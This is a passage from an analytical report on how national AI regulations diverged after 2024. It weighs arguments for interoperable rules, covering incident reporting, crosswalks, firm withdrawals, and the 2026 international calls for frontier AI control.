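The metrics on enforcement and sanctions help a reader judge whether breaching a duty has consequences, which the DPA's percentages don't. But a developer can't use them to work out which images to label, so someone choosing a market to enter would need both kinds of comparison.

### The eleven texts in late 2026

The American part of the sample changed first. When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order, and days later he signed another on removing barriers to AI. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, the administration has since tried to deregulate nationally and to stop the states from regulating AI. The NIST framework remains as voluntary guidance, and the AI Governance Handbook still lists it among the main federal texts. That list omits the Blueprint, which was never binding and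 came from the previous administration.

Of the four bills, only South Korea's has led to a law. Parliament passed the Basic AI Act in 2024, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation*. The science ministry then adjusted the rules for "high-impact" AI through rulemaking, according to *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (2026). This central category was called "high-risk" AI in the bill that Giardini and colleagues studied.

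Brazil's Senate also passed its bill in 2024, but the bill was still before Congress in May 2026, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Regulation*. Canada's bill died when the parliamentary session ended. Morrison Foerster describes two of the new bills that Argentine legislators filed in 2026 to create a national AI framework, so the earlier proposal has evidently not become law.

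China's three regulations remain in force, and the government added separate rules on labelling synthetic content in 2025. The 2024 comparison of watermarking duties is therefore out of date even for China, whose rules have been the most stable.

The EU's AI Act is partly in force. Its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. In 2026 the EU amended the act through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties for one class of high-risk systems to December 2027. In the fairness example, the EU's ban on social scoring already applies, but a firm with a hiring tool doesn't have to meet the act's requirements on biased training data until then.

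Canada and Argentina now have no AI statute to compare, and the American order is no longer in force, so the finding that three requirements appear in all seven jurisdictions describes only June 2024. Since then, governments have diverged on whether to have binding AI rules at all, a question the three layers leave out. The research firm Cullen International compared 14 jurisdictions in a recently updated benchmark. Four had adopted or proposed comprehensive AI laws, five imposed binding duties through amendments to existing laws or secondary legislation, and four relied entirely on voluntary schemes. The United States had no comprehensive federal law and discouraged its states from writing their own, although several had done so.

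## Since 2024: The case for interoperable AI rules

The 2024 comparison showed where AI rulebooks differ, but not whether this causes harm. Fritz and Giardini argue that the differences are harmful in "Why Global Coordination is Necessary for Regulating AI", an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago business school website on competition and regulation.

ProMarket lists the article without a date, but Fritz and Giardini probably wrote it between August and October 2024. They mention a recent ProMarket piece on "bottom-up coordination", almost certainly the one by Borgogno and Perrazzelli, which refers to the AI Act's entry into force on 1 August 2024. They also write that Apple will not bring its AI to Europe, which suggests they were writing before Apple announced a European launch in late October.

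### From compliance costs to lost competition

Fritz and Giardini start from the 2023 essay's argument that uncoordinated rules raise compliance costs and lead some firms to withdraw from markets, with small firms suffering most. They then argue that when a provider leaves a country, other businesses there lose a tool they could have built on, and this loss grows over time. Worldwide, only large firms can afford to stay in every market, which weakens competition and eventually innovation.

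Fritz and Giardini object to uncoordinated and divergent regulation, but say they do not think regulation itself stifles innovation. Firms that leave a country because its law is strict, like the virtual private network providers in India, are therefore poor evidence for their argument.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation* (2025), describe the costs of conflicting rules more precisely. Firms spend time and money finding out what each law requires. They lose economies of scale when they must adapt a product to each market, and network benefits when they must run separate regional versions of a service. But these costs can be small. American and European consumer protection rules differ, yet firms sell many of the same products in both places with different warranties and disclosures.

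The harm from a difference between national rules therefore depends on what it forces a firm to change. Adding a second label to an image takes little work, but if two countries made incompatible demands on how a provider trains a model, it might have to train two models or stop operating in one of the countries.

### How divergence can defeat its own purpose

Fritz and Giardini also argue that governments undermine their own aims by pursuing them separately. Their first example is the duty to report AI incidents, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian or a malfunction causing a data breach. Governments want quick reports so that someone can limit the damage. But their rules differ on when to report, what to include and whom to tell, so a firm may spend time on paperwork instead of fixing the problem.

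Some of this duplication occurs within a single market, because Brazil and the EU require AI reports on top of those already required by cybersecurity and data protection laws. In the EU, a breach caused by an AI system can require an early warning to a cybersecurity authority within 24 hours, a report to a data protection authority within 72 hours and, once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a report to a third authority within 15 days.

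Suppose a firm operates in five markets that each require three such reports, or 15 in total. If the five governments agreed to accept one common AI report, the firm would still have to file 11. If each government merged its own three reports instead, the firm would file only five. International coordination of AI rules alone would therefore solve the smaller part of this problem.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed partly merging incident reporting through a single entry point for reports under several cybersecurity and data protection laws. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The Council of the EU adopted its position on the package in October 2026, as Buza and Taha note in that month's roundup.

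Fritz and Giardini give no case in which reporting delayed a repair. At a large company, lawyers can write the reports while engineers work on the fault. A delay is more plausible at a firm with ten employees, where the same people may have to do both.

Their other example is transparency. Governments require labels or disclosure only in certain situations, for instance for deepfakes or high-risk systems, and few users know which. People used to seeing labels may take a missing label to mean that no AI was involved. Because each country chooses different situations, someone who follows media from several countries has no consistent rule to go by.

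This is plausible for a video that spreads across borders. It is less convincing for a chatbot, because which laws apply often depends on where the user is. The EU's AI Act, for example, can apply to a provider anywhere in the world if its system affects the EU market. Identical rules also wouldn't remove the false sense of security if they had the same gaps. If every country required labels on deepfakes but not on AI-written reviews, people could still mistake an unlabelled review for a human one. To prevent that, governments would need to require labels on more kinds of content, as well as make their rules more similar.

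### Crosswalks and borrowed clauses

As in 2023, Fritz and Giardini want interoperable AI rules rather than a universal rulebook, since countries have competing interests and different values. They think interoperability is urgent because most AI rules are still new.

One step towards interoperability is a crosswalk, a table that matches the items in one framework to those in another. Singapore's media and technology regulator and NIST made one for AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, and NIST's risk management framework. Suppose one framework has an item on recording how a firm tested a model for bias, and the other has an item on assessing fairness. The crosswalk shows the firm that the two items correspond, so it can reuse its records and see what is missing.

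Both frameworks are voluntary, which made this crosswalk easier to agree on because neither government had to accept the other's approval of a product. A similar table for two binding laws would save a firm some research but leave it answerable to both regulators. The 2023 essay went further by including mutual recognition in its definition of interoperability. Others use the word for something closer to uniform law. A policy brief from T20 Brasil, the think-tank group of Brazil's G20 presidency, says legal interoperability includes the harmonization of legal frameworks.

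Fritz and Giardini also want governments to borrow from one another. A country that plans to give people a right to information about AI could learn from Brazil's precise list of what firms must disclose, South Korea's detailed procedure for requesting information, and the EU's exceptions. This could well produce a better law, but borrowing reduces divergence only if many countries copy the same clause, and a country that combined all three would have a rule that matched none of them.

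In their piece, Borgogno and Perrazzelli want each country to start with a forum for its own regulators, like the British one that brings together the authorities for privacy, competition, communications and finance. Regulators from similar jurisdictions, such as Britain and the EU, could then share what they learn. This order suits the incident problem well, since much of the duplication there is domestic.

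### Four cases of withdrawal or delay

As evidence that the AI market is already fragmenting, Fritz and Giardini list four cases in a few lines, without examining their causes.

Meta postponed the EU launch of its AI assistant in June 2024 after Ireland's data protection authority asked it to delay training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The obstacle was one demanding privacy law and doubt about how to apply it. The US has no equivalent law, but that explains only why Meta could launch there first. The assistant reached the EU in March 2025, initially as a text-only service, and Meta began training on Europeans' public posts that May.

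In mid-2024 OpenAI told developers that it would block access to its programming interface from countries it did not support, including China. OpenAI had never officially offered ChatGPT in China, so Fritz and Giardini overstate the change when they call it a full exit. OpenAI gave little explanation. The United States was trying to limit China's access to advanced AI at the time, and China had its own strict rules on chatbots, so geopolitics is at least as likely a cause as the cost of complying with different rulebooks. Chinese AI companies quickly offered to take over the affected customers.

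Apple removed ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese App Store in August 2023, shortly before China's rules on generative AI took effect, and told developers that such apps needed a licence. Again, a single strict rule led to the removal. Apple stayed in China, and in February 2025 Alibaba's chairman confirmed that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold there.

Apple held back its AI features in the EU in June 2024 because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to open their systems to rivals. Fritz and Giardini acknowledge that antitrust rules were the reason, so the case provides little evidence about AI rulebooks. Apple brought the features to European iPhones in the spring of 2025.

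Lancieri and colleagues interpret the European cases differently. They mention Apple's and Meta's decisions to withhold AI from Europe as possible threats, used alongside ordinary lobbying to influence regulation. A company that wants a weaker law has a reason to exaggerate the trouble the law causes, so its public explanation is not reliable evidence of how burdensome the law is.

The four cases show that regulation affects where people can use AI products, and how soon. None shows a firm that could have complied with each country's rules individually but gave up because there were too many versions, and none involves a small AI provider deciding which markets to serve, although Fritz and Giardini think small firms suffer most.

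### Later evidence

Events since 2024 are somewhat better evidence of lasting separation, but not of its cause. The licence for Meta's Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, excluded people and companies based in the EU, although they could still use products built on the models. This restriction directly affected European developers and came after Meta's assistant had launched in Europe. Apple withheld live translation through its AirPods from EU users in September 2025, again citing the Digital Markets Act, but released it to them in December. In July 2025 Digital Watch reported that Meta had refused to endorse the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But the code is voluntary, and Meta didn't leave the EU.

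Older cases follow the same pattern. Lancieri and colleagues note that Google and Meta have withdrawn services from Russia, China, Spain, Australia and Canada to avoid local rules. They also describe how Apple, after the EU required a common charger, put USB-C ports in its new iPhones worldwide instead of making a separate version for Europe, because no other large market insisted on the old port.

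Firms that chose not to enter a market would provide better evidence. Researchers could ask small AI providers which countries they had considered, what complying with each additional rulebook would have cost, and whether a crosswalk or mutual recognition would have changed their decision.

### Is divergence useful or deliberate?

Katrin Kuhlmann, a trade law scholar at Georgetown University, took a more favourable view of differing rules at a December 2023 UN conference session on digital fragmentation, the DPA's own subject. According to Digital Watch's *The State of Digital Fragmentation (Digital Policy Alert)* (2023), a machine-generated summary that may miss some nuances, she saw different laws as a sign that countries were responding to new technology in ways that suited them. New Zealand consults indigenous communities on changes to digital rules, Singapore lets firms try out products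 under supervision, and Australia and Brazil have special provisions for small businesses.

The provisions for small businesses are a good counterexample to Fritz and Giardini's argument. They make a country's rules different from its neighbours', but they also help the firms that Fritz and Giardini worry about. Removing them to make laws more alike could hurt those firms. Fritz and Giardini do accept some divergence, however, and Kuhlmann, according to the same summary, supports interoperability and mutual recognition. Australia, for example, could keep an exemption for small firms and still accept an incident report written for another country.

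Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, offers a reason to let rules differ for longer. He compares two accounts of how the AI Act might influence other countries. Under the "Brussels effect", firms and governments adopt EU rules because the European market is so large. Under experimentalist governance, nobody knows yet which rules work, so governments try different ones, watch the results and copy selectively. Crum thinks the second account fits AI better. The AI Act leaves many standards to be set later and combines national supervision of most high-risk systems with central supervision of general-purpose models, so the EU is itself still experimenting.

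Crum's argument also casts doubt on the costs, because he expects providers to adapt AI applications to different markets easily, as they already do with many smartphone apps. This is reasonable for a hiring tool or a disclosure notice, but less so for the general-purpose model an application is built on, which costs far more to change. Crum bases his forecast on the nature of AI and the text of the act, and offers no data on what firms or regulators did.

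Crum, Fritz and Giardini agree more than their terminology suggests. Governments can learn from one another's experiments only if someone records what each has tried, which is the purpose of the DPA's database and CLaiRK. They differ mainly on timing. Fritz and Giardini want governments to connect their rules before they become settled, while Crum's reasoning implies that early agreement could fix a bad rule in place. That risk is much greater for a common definition of high-risk AI than for a common format for incident reports, which carries little risk because it would make the results of different rules easier to compare.

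The objection from Lancieri and colleagues is harder to answer. Fritz and Giardini describe fragmentation as an unintended consequence and suggest better information as part of the solution. Lancieri and colleagues think governments often diverge on purpose, to protect their own industries or to keep control of a technology they consider vital to national security. They expect fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation, mostly within blocs of friendly countries. They also warn that companies can play governments off against each other until all of them weaken their rules.

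Buza and Taha report that China consulted in October 2026 on adding 23 AI technologies to its export controls. This separation is deliberate, and no crosswalk would change its purpose. Fritz and Giardini can reply that they never expected competing interests to disappear, and that many of the differences they found have little strategic value. A government gains no obvious national advantage from having its own incident form, for example. Their case is strongest for such administrative details and weakest for content control, export limits and access to data.

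### How far governments have coordinated

Governments have issued many joint statements since 2024. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, all EU member states and China supported a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, according to Crum, while the United States and Britain declined.

Concern about the most advanced systems, known as frontier models, has since led to more specific demands. On 21 September 2026 the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It also asks governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. It calls on UN members to explore an international institution that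 could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models reach certain capabilities.

Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Hallas (2026) reported in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that the United States did not join. Of the seven jurisdictions in the 2024 comparison, only Canada and the EU were among the first signatories.

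National rulemaking continued meanwhile. In the September 2026 roundup, Buza and Yönt Gökcen list the Call and a statement by G20 innovation ministers alongside a new Chinese safety framework, an Italian decree on liability under the AI Act, and an Australian bill on AI "kill switches" and data centres. In October, the EU and Canada issued a joint statement on AI safety and governance. In November, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) stressed that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Britain and Norway also agreed to cooperate on AI security and international governance in their *Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026).

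In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Its four guardrails are human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and beneficial use. Britain intends to seek this agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That is close to the order Fritz and Giardini recommend, since a country without an AI law can still fit its rules to a common standard.

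Both initiatives are more concrete than the OECD AI Principles because they name specific requirements, such as independent evaluation and incident reporting. But they omit the details on which Fritz and Giardini found so much divergence. The Call doesn't define a serious incident, set a reporting deadline, or say who should receive the report or who would make testing mandatory. Burnham asks developers to be "quick to report incidents" but doesn't say how quick. Britain's separate cybersecurity bill would require firms to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The 2023 essay used national deadlines of this kind as an example of heterogeneity.

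Both proposals also focus on frontier models and the risk of losing control of them. An agreement on those topics would do little for a firm that sells hiring software in Brazil and the EU, or for a user who wants to know whether a video is AI-generated. The details may come first for frontier models, since Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.
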